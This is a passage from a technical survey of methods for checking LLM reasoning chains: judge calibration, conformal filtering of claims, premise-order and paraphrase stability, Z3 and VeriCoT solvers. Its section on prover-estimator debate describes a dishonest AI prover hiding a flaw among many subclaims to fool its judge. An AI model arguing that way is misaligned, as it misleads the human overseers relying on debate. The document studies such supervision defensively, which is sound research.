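Whether a judge counts as calibrated depends on how researchers turn readers' ratings into labels. For example, 60% of readers might say that each of 100 claims follows, and a judge might score every claim 0.6. If the label for each claim comes from one randomly chosen reader, about 60 of the claims count as correct and the judge is almost perfectly calibrated. If the label is the majority verdict, all 100 count as correct and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4.

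Mathematics has this problem too, but to a lesser degree. ProcessBench leaves out solutions its experts couldn't agree on, so calibration measured on it covers only the clearer cases.

### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated chain

A simple way to score a chain is to multiply the confidence in its steps. Lin and colleagues, who study multi-step AI agents, use a coin example to show why this can fail. Suppose two steps each succeed only when the same fair coin lands heads. Each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is calibrated. The product is 0.25, but both steps succeed in 50% of cases. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the product is still 0.25, but the chain never succeeds.

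For two steps with probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being correct and a correlation of ρ between them, the chance that both are correct is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both probabilities are 0.9, their product is 0.81. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the real chance that both are correct is 0.855. The product is too low because the errors tend to occur together.

Multiplying the step scores gives the exact probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier steps are. The judge's task in ARES is close to estimating this conditional probability, since it scores each claim with the accepted claims as premises. But accepted claims are not always correct, and the judge's score may not match the true probability.

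Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the product of calibrated confidences can be off on average. Let c₁, …, c_T be the confidences in the T steps and R the chance that every step is correct. Then

|average of (c₁ × … × c_T) − R| ≤ Σ |u_k − p_k| + Σ |q_k − p_k|,

with both sums running from step 2 to step T. Here p_k is the overall chance that step k is correct, and q_k is the chance that it is correct given that all the earlier steps are. The number u_k is the average product of the confidences up to step k, divided by the average product up to step k − 1. The first sum therefore measures how strongly the confidences depend on each other, and the second does the same for the correctness of the steps.

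This bound covers only the average bias. If the product is 0.9 for half of all chains and 0.1 for the rest, and half the chains in each group are correct, the average bias is zero but every score is off by 0.4. The bound also becomes useless for long chains. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of being correct when all earlier steps are correct. If the correlation between each step being correct and all earlier steps being correct is about 0.13, the second sum alone exceeds 1, which is already the most that two probabilities can differ by.

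Measurements suggest that overconfidence is a larger problem than correlation between steps. In one experiment, the models answered linked questions in a shared context. The product of their stated confidences was on average 0.47 higher than the product of the steps' real accuracies. Correlation raised the real success rate by only 0.05, so the models still overstated their reliability by about 0.42. The effect of correlation was larger in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, reaching 0.13 by step 20. Across the experiments, stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Calculating a single expected calibration error (ECE) over early and late steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

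### When the judge shares the reasoner's blind spots

If steps tend to be right or wrong together, multiplying their scores underestimates the chance that all of them are correct. Shared mistakes between the reasoner and the judge push the product too high, because the judge is then more likely to miss the errors the reasoner makes. Lin and colleagues warn that agents with similar training may agree because they make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement adds little support.

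Suppose a reasoner gets 100 out of 1,000 steps wrong, and two judges check the steps without ever flagging a correct one. The first judge is an unrelated model that misses 10% of the errors. The second is the reasoner's own model, and it misses 60% of them because the misunderstanding that caused an error also makes the step look right.

| Judge | Wrong steps accepted | Share of accepted steps that are wrong | Chance that 20 accepted steps are all correct |
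|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 10 | 1.1% | 80% |
| Same model | 60 | 6.3% | 28% |

The last column assumes that the remaining errors are independent. Both judges might give every accepted step a score of 0.99, which is about right for the first judge and far too high for the second.

More runs of ARES wouldn't reveal the difference, because they all use the same judge. Calibrating the judge on another model's chains wouldn't either, so the labelled chains should come from the reasoner the checker will be used on. DeepSeek-R1 had weaker results on its own chains in the DeltaBench tests, which is one sign that the concern is realistic.

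### Confidence at later steps

Some methods take a model's confidence in a step from the probabilities it assigned to the step's tokens as it wrote them. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured how well this kind of confidence is calibrated at different points in a chain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems, the expected calibration error was 0.186 at the first step and 0.312 at the eighth.

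Zhao had no labels for individual steps, so Zhao compared the confidence in a step with whether the final answer was right. A correct fourth step therefore counts as an error if the solution fails at step six. For this reason, these numbers don't show that the model became worse at judging steps.

The ECE may also rise at later steps because harder problems tend to need more steps, so the later measurements may contain more of them. At the first step, the confidence for all 300 problems fell between 0.802 and 0.818, while 63% of the final answers were right. That gap accounts for nearly all of the ECE of 0.186. Average confidence stayed almost constant at later steps, so the ECE of 0.312 at step eight suggests an accuracy of around 50% among the chains that reached it.

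The reported rank correlation between position and ECE is only 0.27 (p = 0.45), whereas the steady increase Zhao describes across the eight positions would give a correlation of 1. The evidence therefore better supports a difference between the first and last positions than a gradual trend.

In the same experiment, calibration depended heavily on how Zhao converted token probabilities to confidence. Four formulas ranked the problems identically, but their ECE at the first step ranged from 0.133 to 0.265.

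### Rescaling the scores

If a judge is consistently overconfident, researchers can adjust its scores with labelled examples. You and colleagues suggest temperature scaling, which replaces a score s with

1 / (1 + ((1 − s)/s)^(1/T)).

The temperature T is the same for every score, and researchers choose the value that best fits the labels. A temperature above 1 moves scores closer to 0.5. With T = 2, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.80 becomes 0.67.

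The formula preserves the order of the judge's scores and leaves scores of exactly 0 and 1 unchanged, so it can't correct the score for "Very Likely", which is worth 1 on the seven-point scale. With so few labels, it makes more sense to measure how often steps with each label are correct and use that as the score. If 88% of the steps marked "Very Likely" are correct, their score should be 0.88.

Rescaling the judge's scores can make it harder to tell a chain with a sound start from one with a wrong start. A temperature of 2 also raises a score of 0.05 to 0.19, so unsupported claims join the premises more often. In the earlier example, where the judge gave 0.95 to supported claims and 0.05 to unsupported ones, τ after five steps was 0.80 for the chain with a sound start and 0.20 for the one with a wrong start. With a temperature of 2, these values would be 0.55 and 0.45. Researchers who adjust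 the judge's scores therefore need to test τ again on whole chains.

### Choosing a cut-off

Someone who only needs a verdict on each step can keep the scores as they are and tune the cut-off on labelled chains, as You and colleagues did. Tuning the cut-off corrects for a judge whose scores are all too high or too low. It can't undo the effect of those scores on the premises, because ARES uses the scores before applying the cut-off.

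The best cut-off depends on the length of the chains and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to correct and wrong steps, but a hospital may care much more about missed errors than about false alarms. If the scores are calibrated, the cut-off can be calculated from how much worse one mistake is than the other. For example, if missing an error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the checker should flag every step that scores below 0.9.

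Calibration on one kind of problem may not carry over to another. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers questions using Wikipedia. One part plans the searches, another evaluates the evidence and a third writes the answer. The system estimates the reliability of each part and treats the answer as reliable only if all three parts are. The table gives the ECE for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Nano on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks.

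| Source of the confidence | StrategyQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.15–0.22 | 0.34–0.37 |
| Evaluator | 0.12–0.21 | 0.42–0.47 |
| Answer writer | 0.37–0.42 | 0.25–0.27 |
| All three combined | 0.48–0.49 | 0.11–0.14 |

On HotpotQA, the combined rule was fairly well calibrated even though each of its three parts was poorly calibrated. On StrategyQA, it was worse calibrated than any of its parts. The rule tends to predict failure, which fits HotpotQA, where the models often failed, better than StrategyQA, where they were right much more often. The good result on HotpotQA may therefore be due more to the difficulty of the questions than to the method.

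### Filtering a solution with labelled examples

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chains of reasoning. The method removes doubtful claims from a solution so that what remains is free of errors in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

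An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto removed doubtful claims one at a time, which can leave gaps. In a problem about points on a straight line, it removed one of two expressions for the slope but kept the next step, which begins "Setting these equal". Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require the result to be coherently factual, meaning that each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and a body of accepted knowledge, such as a maths textbook. This is close to soundness as used here, with the textbook added to the base claims.

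GPT-4 first splits a solution into claims. GPT-4o then draws a deducibility graph, which links each claim to the claims it needs. The graph must include enough links that each claim has sufficient support among its ancestors, meaning the claims that lead to it directly or through other claims. Extra links are less harmful than missing ones, and the graph doesn't have to show which claims are true.

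Each claim then gets a risk score. GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and a claim that appears in few of them gets a high score. The score measures how consistently the model repeats a claim, not whether earlier claims entail it. A second version averages a claim's risk with the median risk of the claims that depend on it.

The program next builds a series of shortened solutions. For each possible limit on risk, it keeps the claims within the limit and then removes any claim that has lost one of its ancestors. Here is how this would work for the faulty fraction chain if the five steps had risks of 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, and each step depended on the one before it:

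| Limit on risk | Steps within the limit | Steps kept | Contains an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0.1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | no |
| 0.4 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2 | no |
| 0.6 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| 0.7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes |

At a limit of 0.4, judging each claim separately would keep step 5, the wrong answer x = 5. The graph removes step 5 because step 4 is missing. The first error appears at a limit of 0.6, which is this solution's failure point.

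To choose a limit for new problems, the researchers find the failure point of each solution in a labelled calibration set of 50. For an error rate of 10%, the limit must stay below the fifth-lowest failure point. The program then applies this limit to each new solution and outputs the claims that remain.

### What the filter guarantees

The proof assumes that the new problem is drawn from the same source as the labelled ones, so its failure point is equally likely to have any rank among all 51. The filtered solution can contain an error only if that failure point is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%.

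This guarantee doesn't require good risk scores or an accurate graph. If the scores are poor, errors appear at low limits in the calibration set, so the filter removes more claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also prove that the success rate exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of labelled solutions. This upper bound requires sound graphs and assumes that every unfiltered solution contains an error.

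The guarantee holds only on average across problems. If four-fifths of the problems are easy, a filter with a 90% success rate could succeed on 97.5% of the easy problems and only 60% of the hard ones. The guarantee does not apply if the new problems differ from the calibration set, for instance by being harder or coming from another subject. It also depends on the quality of the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that whether a claim is deducible depends on the reader, since a step that is obvious to a mathematician may be a gap for a schoolchild.

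On MATH, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% coherent factuality while keeping nearly 90% of them. The success rates stayed within the predicted limits when annotators checked the filtered solutions directly. The method that judged claims separately missed the target for coherent factuality. On FELM, a set of word problems, calibration was slightly off. Faulty graphs could explain this, because annotators there judged individual claims on the assumption that the graphs were right.

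The researchers checked ten of GPT-4o's graphs by hand, and all ten met the definition, compared with only four of ten from Llama 3.1 70B. But GPT-4o had trouble with longer solutions, which is a serious limitation for a method meant for multi-step reasoning.

A filtered solution can be free of errors without answering the question. At a 10% error rate, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the earlier method. Removing every claim would also count as a success. The filtered steps can still be useful as a starting point, however. When the researchers gave them back to the model and asked it to complete the solution, it made fewer errors than it had from scratch:

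| Chosen error rate | Errors from scratch | Errors after separate filtering | Errors after filtering with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 28% | 17% | 11% |
| 15% | 28% | 19% | 14% |

### An extension to scientific text

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) adapts the method to science problems by requiring each claim to agree with physical laws as well as follow from the earlier claims. Checking agreement with physical laws adds little in principle, because anything deducible from the laws already agrees with them, but in practice it can catch errors that the system's test of deducibility has missed.

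Their system also checks claims as the model generates them. In a problem about an object on a slope, the model generates the claim that the normal force does work, which is wrong because that force acts at right angles to the motion. The system rejects the claim and has the model continue from the last verified point. The original filter would only delete the claim and whatever depends on it.

Mo and colleagues report that 91.7% of outputs were scientifically valid at an error rate of 10%. On PhyX, a benchmark of physics problems with images, the system answered 50.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 49.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The paper gives GPT-4's score as 45.8% in one place and 43.5% in another, so the size of the improvement over GPT-4 is uncertain. As with the original filter, valid reasoning is much more common than correct answers. Rewriting changes the kind of text the model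 produces, so the statistical guarantee holds only if the calibration examples were rewritten in the same way.

### Two kinds of guarantee

The bound for ARES limits only the sampling error in τ, so it differs from the conformal guarantee in almost every respect.

| | ARES bound | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the output with | the judge's own exact scores | labels from people |
| Applies to | every claim in one chain | a new problem, on average |
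| Requires | enough runs | labelled solutions to similar problems |
| If the judge or risk score is useless | errors pass with precise scores | the filter removes more claims, perhaps all of them |

ARES needs no labels to compute τ, which makes it easier to use in a new field, but its bound can't show whether the judge is overconfident. The conformal filter has a stronger guarantee, but it needs labels and deletes claims. The two can be combined because the conformal theorem holds for any risk score, so a checker could use 1 − τ in place of the count from five extra answers. An overconfident judge would then make the filter remove more claims, but the error rate would stay within its limit for problems like those in the calibration set.

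## How easily the verdicts change

A verdict on a claim should change if the checker removes a premise that the claim depends on, but not if it lists the same premises in a different order. "Stability" can therefore mean two things. A claim is stable if it still follows after the checker adds or removes premises, and a judge is stable if it gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Neither property makes a verdict correct, since a judge that accepts every claim is perfectly stable.

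### Where the term comes from

The "stability" in ARES's name comes from research on feature attributions, which explain a model's prediction by picking out the parts of the input that mattered most. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) describe a model that labels a photo "goldfish" and gives the same label when given only the most important quarter of the photo, but changes it to "axolotl" when one more patch is added. They call an explanation stable if adding more features never changes the prediction. If an explanation uses k of n features, there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ sets of features to check.

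Xue and colleagues altered the model to get a guarantee without checking every case. Their smoothed version keeps each feature with probability λ and averages the original model's output over many random selections. Adding one feature can then change a label's score by at most λ.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) replaced the all-or-nothing property with a rate, τᵣ, which is the share of additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it from random samples and bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality.

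Four of the ARES researchers worked on one or both of these papers. ARES reuses the symbol τ, the strings of ones and zeros, the sampling bound (extended to cover m claims) and the settings ε = δ = 0.1, with claims in place of image patches.

However, Jin and colleagues' τ measures how often the prediction stays the same, while the τ in ARES is the average score. Suppose one claim scores 0.5 with every set of premises, and another scores 1 with half of the sets and 0 with the rest. Both have a τ of 0.5 in ARES, but only the second claim's score depends on which premises are present. Reporting the spread of the scores alongside the average would distinguish the two claims.

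ARES's score is closer to the smoothed model of 2023. For the first derived claim, including each base claim with probability 0.95 is the same as smoothing with λ = 0.95. But at that setting, the guarantee still allows one premise to change the score by as much as 0.95, which is almost no limit.

### When an extra premise weakens a conclusion

Deductive entailment is monotonic, meaning that if a set of premises entails a claim, the claim still follows when more premises are added. This gives a simple way to test a judge without labels. If a line of algebra follows from the existing premises and adding another premise lowers its score, the judge has made a mistake.

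Everyday inference isn't monotonic, so adding a premise can weaken a conclusion. In the example from You and colleagues, the claim that Sarah is going for an evening run scores 0.85. If another premise states that she then got into her car and drove away, the score might fall to 0.10.

This affects any method that averages over premise sets. Suppose the reasoner made up the drive, and nothing in the passage supports it. A neutral claim scores 0.5 on the seven-point scale, so the drive is included in half the sampled premise sets. The evening run then scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.475, which means an invented detail has nearly halved the score of a reasonable inference.

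The judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject the drive when it does follow from the passage. Every run then leaves it out, and the evening run keeps its score of 0.85. In deduction, a missing premise can only make a perfect judge reject more claims, so false rejections make the checker too strict, but in everyday inference they can also make it too lenient.

### The order of the premises

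The order of the premises does not change what follows from them, but it can affect how people and language models reason. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites a 1997 study of this effect in people and reports that most of the language models tested committed significantly fewer fallacies when the order of the premises was reversed.

Some effects in older models were very large. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". On one type, Code Llama 13B's performance rose from 0% to about 80% when the premise about a specific case came before the general rule. GPT-4 Turbo got worse with the same change.

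Newer models are less sensitive to premise order on simple problems. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described lines of 4 to 1,024 people in statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked models whether one person was in front of another. Shuffling the premises changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and their mini versions, with GPT-5's reasoning set to the minimum.

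Order still matters on harder problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asked four models whether all the logical conditions in a set could be true together. Shuffling the conditions significantly changed performance on every type of problem. On one type, shuffling improved performance, possibly because adjacent related conditions had led the models to settle on the wrong structure early.

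### Irrelevant premises

Under the basic rule, the judge receives every accepted claim, and in a long chain most of them are irrelevant to the current step. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which irrelevant information lowered accuracy on maths problems.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested how irrelevant rules affect models with publicly available weights, keeping the required deduction at four steps. Most models stayed accurate with 32 extra rules, although Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b were still right every time with 128 extra rules. DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% with 64, so neither size nor reasoning training guarantees accuracy when irrelevant rules are added.

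The content of the extra text matters as well as the amount. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distractors resembling the question lowered accuracy more and made models reason for longer, apparently because the models treated them as useful information. The claims in a reasoning chain are often distractors of this kind, since they are about the same problem and reuse its names and numbers.

Average accuracy can hide most of the changes in a model's answers. When Jiang and Zhai added comparisons between unrelated people, GPT-5-mini's answers changed from right to wrong in 14.8% of cases and from wrong to right in 14.6%. Its accuracy hardly changed, although 29% of its answers did. In a step-by-step check, these changes don't cancel out in the same way, because each one adds or removes a premise for later steps.

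You et al. used a version of ClaimTrees to test ARES with irrelevant claims. They built trees with several starting symbols (sources) whose derivations lead to the same final symbol, then removed one rule. Steps on one branch are mostly irrelevant to the others. The table shows macro-F1 with GPT-4o-mini, plus or minus the standard deviation over five test splits. ARES included each base claim with probability 0.95.

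| Tree | ARES | Entail-Prev | Entail-Base | Whole-chain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sources, depth 3 | 0.927 ± 0.081 | 0.863 ± 0.039 | 0.837 ± 0.134 | 0.875 ± 0.035 |
| 3 sources, depth 5 | 0.887 ± 0.146 | 0.761 ± 0.097 | 0.610 ± 0.091 | 0.796 ± 0.169 |
| 5 sources, depth 3 | 0.875 ± 0.222 | 0.799 ± 0.191 | 0.729 ± 0.167 | 0.770 ± 0.201 |
| 5 sources, depth 5 | 0.920 ± 0.139 | 0.783 ± 0.095 | 0.610 ± 0.083 | 0.881 ± 0.111 |

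You et al. conclude that ARES can filter out irrelevant claims, and that the other methods suffer more from depth than from width. ARES has the highest average in every row, but its lead over the next-best method is always smaller than its own standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.22 is especially large for test splits that overlap so much, so there were probably few examples in total.

The whole-chain judge's results don't fit the conclusion about depth. Its score fell from its level on the smallest trees by 10.5 points when the number of sources rose to five, and by 7.9 points when the depth did. It scored highest on the trees that were both wide and deep.

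Each tree in the test also contains both a broken rule and irrelevant branches, so some of ARES's lead may come from handling propagated errors, as on ordinary ClaimTrees chains. Adding irrelevant claims to a fixed chain and counting how many verdicts change would isolate the effect of the irrelevant claims.

### Paraphrases and prompts

In Jiang and Zhai's experiment, rewording the premises lowered accuracy much more than shuffling them did. They changed sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", which means the same. Rewording all the premises lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 9.1 points and GPT-5's by 11.2, compared with shuffling alone.

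Even the choice of direction affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. The same change raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.4% to 86.2%.

Letting a model reason before answering removed most of the problem. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on lines of up to 1,024 people. In the reworded version, the researchers reversed some comparisons and shuffled the premises.

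| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

With 2,048 people, high effort gave 94.0% accuracy on the original wording but 65.0% on the reworded version. Few reasoning chains have that many premises, so the results in the table are more relevant for most uses. But the task is easier than many real steps, because the questions were always about the two ends of the line and a model can answer them from a single premise that mentions one of those people.

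*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested entailment verdicts more directly by rewriting premises and conclusions from three logic benchmarks, using laws of logic that preserve meaning. For example, "all birds can fly" becomes "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". A model that changes its verdict after a rewrite must be wrong at least once, so the test can find mistakes even when the right answer is unknown. All six models tested were sometimes inconsistent, most often when the rewrite changed the symbols or the conclusion. Giving them worked examples with step-by-step reasoning helped only partly.

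A paraphrase test has to ensure that the paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of replacing "my car has four wheels" with "my vehicle has four wheels". In their example, the first sentence entails "I own a car" but the second doesn't, so a judge should change its verdict.

Smaller, older models also do worse on paraphrases. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that rewording science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Different kinds of rewording can have opposite effects. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), paraphrasing changed Llama 3 8B's average score on a test of social bias by only 0.12%, but a formal style raised it by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%.

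The verdicts also vary with the judge's instructions. You et al. used simpler prompts for DeltaBench than for the other datasets, but they don't report scores for the prompts they rejected, so their results don't show how much the wording mattered. Changing the prompt can have a large effect. For example, removing a worked example reversed GPT-3.5's bias on Last Letters.

Anyone who uses the checker in a new field will also have to choose a prompt. Trying several prompts on labelled steps would show how many verdicts depend on that choice. Without labels, the share of steps on which the prompts disagree is still a useful warning.

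### Repeated runs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. If a judge is right 90% of the time on a given step, and its runs are independent, two runs will disagree about that step 18% of the time. Some of the disagreement between an original and a paraphrase may therefore come from this randomness rather than the wording. An experiment on wording needs a control that repeats identical prompts, and Jiang and Zhai included such controls.

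Running ARES more times doesn't average out this variation, because the program reuses the judge's first score for each premise set. Suppose the judge accepts each correct claim 97% of the time. In a chain of ten correct claims, it would have a 26% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one on its first try. All 265 runs would then repeat the mistake. Scoring each premise set several times and storing the average would reduce this risk, but each repetition adds computation.

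### How finely the text is cut

The same reasoning can also get different verdicts depending on how it is split into claims. Suppose the faulty fraction chain had combined two steps into one claim, "The denominator is 3x − 7, so x / (3x − 7) = 3/5." The judge should reject this claim because the question gives 2/5, but the checker then also discards the correct expression for the denominator. If the two steps are separate claims, it discards only the equation.

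The size of the claims can also change the scores. Suppose a judge labels each step of a ten-step chain "Likely", worth 0.8, if the previous claim is among the premises, and gives it 0 otherwise. The final claim then has a τ of 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. If someone merges the steps into five pairs and the judge still answers "Likely" each time, the final τ is 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.3, the conclusion fails with ten steps and passes with five, although the text is the same. The two versions would agree only if the judge gave each merged claim about 0.64, the product of its two parts' scores.

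Dividing the text into smaller pieces isn't always better. A sentence fragment may lose the words that show what "it" refers to, and each extra claim gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. You et al. don't compare different ways of dividing the same chain, so their experiments don't measure the size of this effect on real reasoning.

### Arguments that hinge on small changes

A related problem arises in debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person judges only a small part of the argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes, and the process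 repeats with that subclaim until the question is simple enough for a person to judge.

The estimator's probabilities defend against arguments with hidden flaws. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. One of these subclaims is false, but finding it could require factoring the number, which may be infeasible for both the prover and the estimator. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true and still reject the main claim, because its probabilities account for one of the subclaims being false.

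The drawback is that the estimator can defeat an honest argument with 1,000 essential steps in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. Suppose the answer to each subclaim changes with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if

Pr(the answer to the main claim changes) ≤ ρ · ε

for every such pattern of changes, including patterns in which the changes are related. A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument.

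Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn this claim. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supportive study has a 1/4 chance of being changed and the claim is always overturned, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

In a proof where every step is essential, one error is enough to break the proof. If there are q steps and no two errors occur together, the chance of an error somewhere is qε, so ρ equals q, which is Adams's bound again.

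Splitting a long proof into several levels doesn't solve the problem. With d levels, an honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Suppose an argument has three levels and each claim rests on nine subclaims, all of them true. If every subclaim is essential, ρ is 9 and the guaranteed reward is 1/6,561. If each claim needs only a majority of its nine subclaims, at least five have to fail for the claim to fail, so ρ is 9/5 and the reward is about 1/10. A tiny reward slows training, because the systems need many debates to learn that honesty is rewarded.

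Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that a stable argument relies on independent evidence. If the estimator assigns each piece of evidence a 90% probability, it should assign the main claim a higher one, say 95%. In a chain of essential steps, each step instead adds to the doubt about the conclusion. Beth Barnes pointed out in a comment on the post that the stability condition excluded proofs and any other argument in which errors accumulate.

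A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original definition of stability. A long proof can count as stable under the new definition, but only with a large ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future versions could handle mathematical subclaims separately by requiring computer-checkable proofs. When an argument is unstable, the method is less useful because some true claims fail, but it is no less safe because the estimator can still defeat false claims.

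A long chain in ARES can be just as sensitive. Suppose each of fifty steps scores 0.99 if the previous claim is among the premises and 0 otherwise. The conclusion has a τ of 0.61 and passes a cut-off of 0.5. If a new prompt lowers each score to 0.98, τ falls to 0.36 and the conclusion fails. With a second, independent derivation of the same length, the chance that at least one derivation holds would be 84% with the first prompt and 60% with the second, so the conclusion would pass both times.

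## Using a logic solver as the judge

Most of the judges described so far are language models, so their verdicts can change with the prompt, the wording or the run. A logic solver such as Z3 avoids this variation. A language model translates each claim into a formula, and the solver checks whether it follows from the formulas already accepted. The solver's answer is exact and repeatable for the formulas, but it applies to the original claims only if the translation kept their meaning.

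### How a solver tests a step

To test whether premises S entail a claim C, the solver adds "not C" to S and looks for a way to make all the formulas true together. If there is none, S entails C. For the train to Leeds, the formulas would be:

- Every train to Leeds stops at York: ∀x (Leeds(x) → York(x))
- This train goes to Leeds: Leeds(t)
- This train does not stop at York: ¬York(t)

The premises and the negation of York(t) can't all be true, so the claim York(t) follows. Running the test again with the claim in place of its negation shows whether the premises contradict it.

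| Can S and "not C" both hold? | Can S and C both hold? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | entailed |
| yes | no | contradicted |
| yes | yes | neither |
| no | no | S contradicts itself |

In the last case S entails every claim, so a checker has to test the premises for consistency before it trusts a pass.

Small translation errors can change the verdict. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another. A solver treats the two words as unrelated. A model may also drop the "for all" from a rule or add a premise that isn't in the text.

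Even a literal translation can make Z3 reject a valid step. In the fraction problem, 5x = 6x − 14 follows from x / (3x − 7) = 2/5. But Z3 lets division by zero take any value, so x = 7/3 counts as a counterexample: the denominator is zero, and the fraction can still equal 2/5. The step passes once the translator adds that 3x − 7 is not zero, which a human reader takes for granted.

### VeriCoT and its generated premises

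A solver can't fill in the premises that writers leave out. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, have a language model supply them. Their method, VeriCoT, handles each step as follows:

1. Translate the step into a formula, adding new symbols if the existing ones aren't enough. If this keeps failing, mark the step untranslatable.
2. If the established formulas contradict the step, mark it as a contradiction.
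3. If they entail the step, accept it.
4. Otherwise, ask the model for premises from the question, the source documents or common sense. Translate them and discard any that conflict with the established formulas.
5. If the remaining premises are enough to entail the step, accept it and keep them. If not, mark the step ungrounded.

The paper's example asks whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

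| Step | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | the same statement | question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the year minus their birth year | common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | document |
| Charlie qualifies | none needed | |

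The added premise in the first row is identical to the step. This is harmless here because the question contains the statement. But a premise that repeats the step always entails it, so if VeriCoT only tested premises for consistency, it could accept any claim that doesn't contradict the established formulas.

For example, suppose the reasoner had written that Charlie is at most 15. The paper states that VeriCoT would report a contradiction, but the premise about age only sets an upper limit of 18, and an age of 14 is consistent with both the premise and the claim. The solver would find the claim neither entailed nor contradicted, so an unreliable premise generator could make it entailed by adding "Charlie is at most 15" as a premise.

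The safeguard is an optional second prompt that asks a language model whether each premise comes from the source or is acceptable common sense. The model approved 87% to 96% of the premises drawn from the text and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones. The method still depends on the kind of judgment the solver was meant to replace, but that judgment now applies to the premises, where a person can inspect it more easily.

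VeriCoT also starts with no established formulas and adds facts from the text only when a step needs them, so it can miss a conflict with the text. In a puzzle about animals, one step was that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another. The rabbit also eats the dog in the puzzle, but VeriCoT hadn't added that fact, so it marked the step ungrounded instead of contradicted. As printed, the algorithm still adds an ungrounded step to the established formulas, so later steps can pass by relying on it, although the chain as a whole fails.

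Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter (artificial facts and rules), BioASQ and SARA (US tax law). They report how often chains passed and how often those that passed had the right answer. The last column is calculated from their figures.

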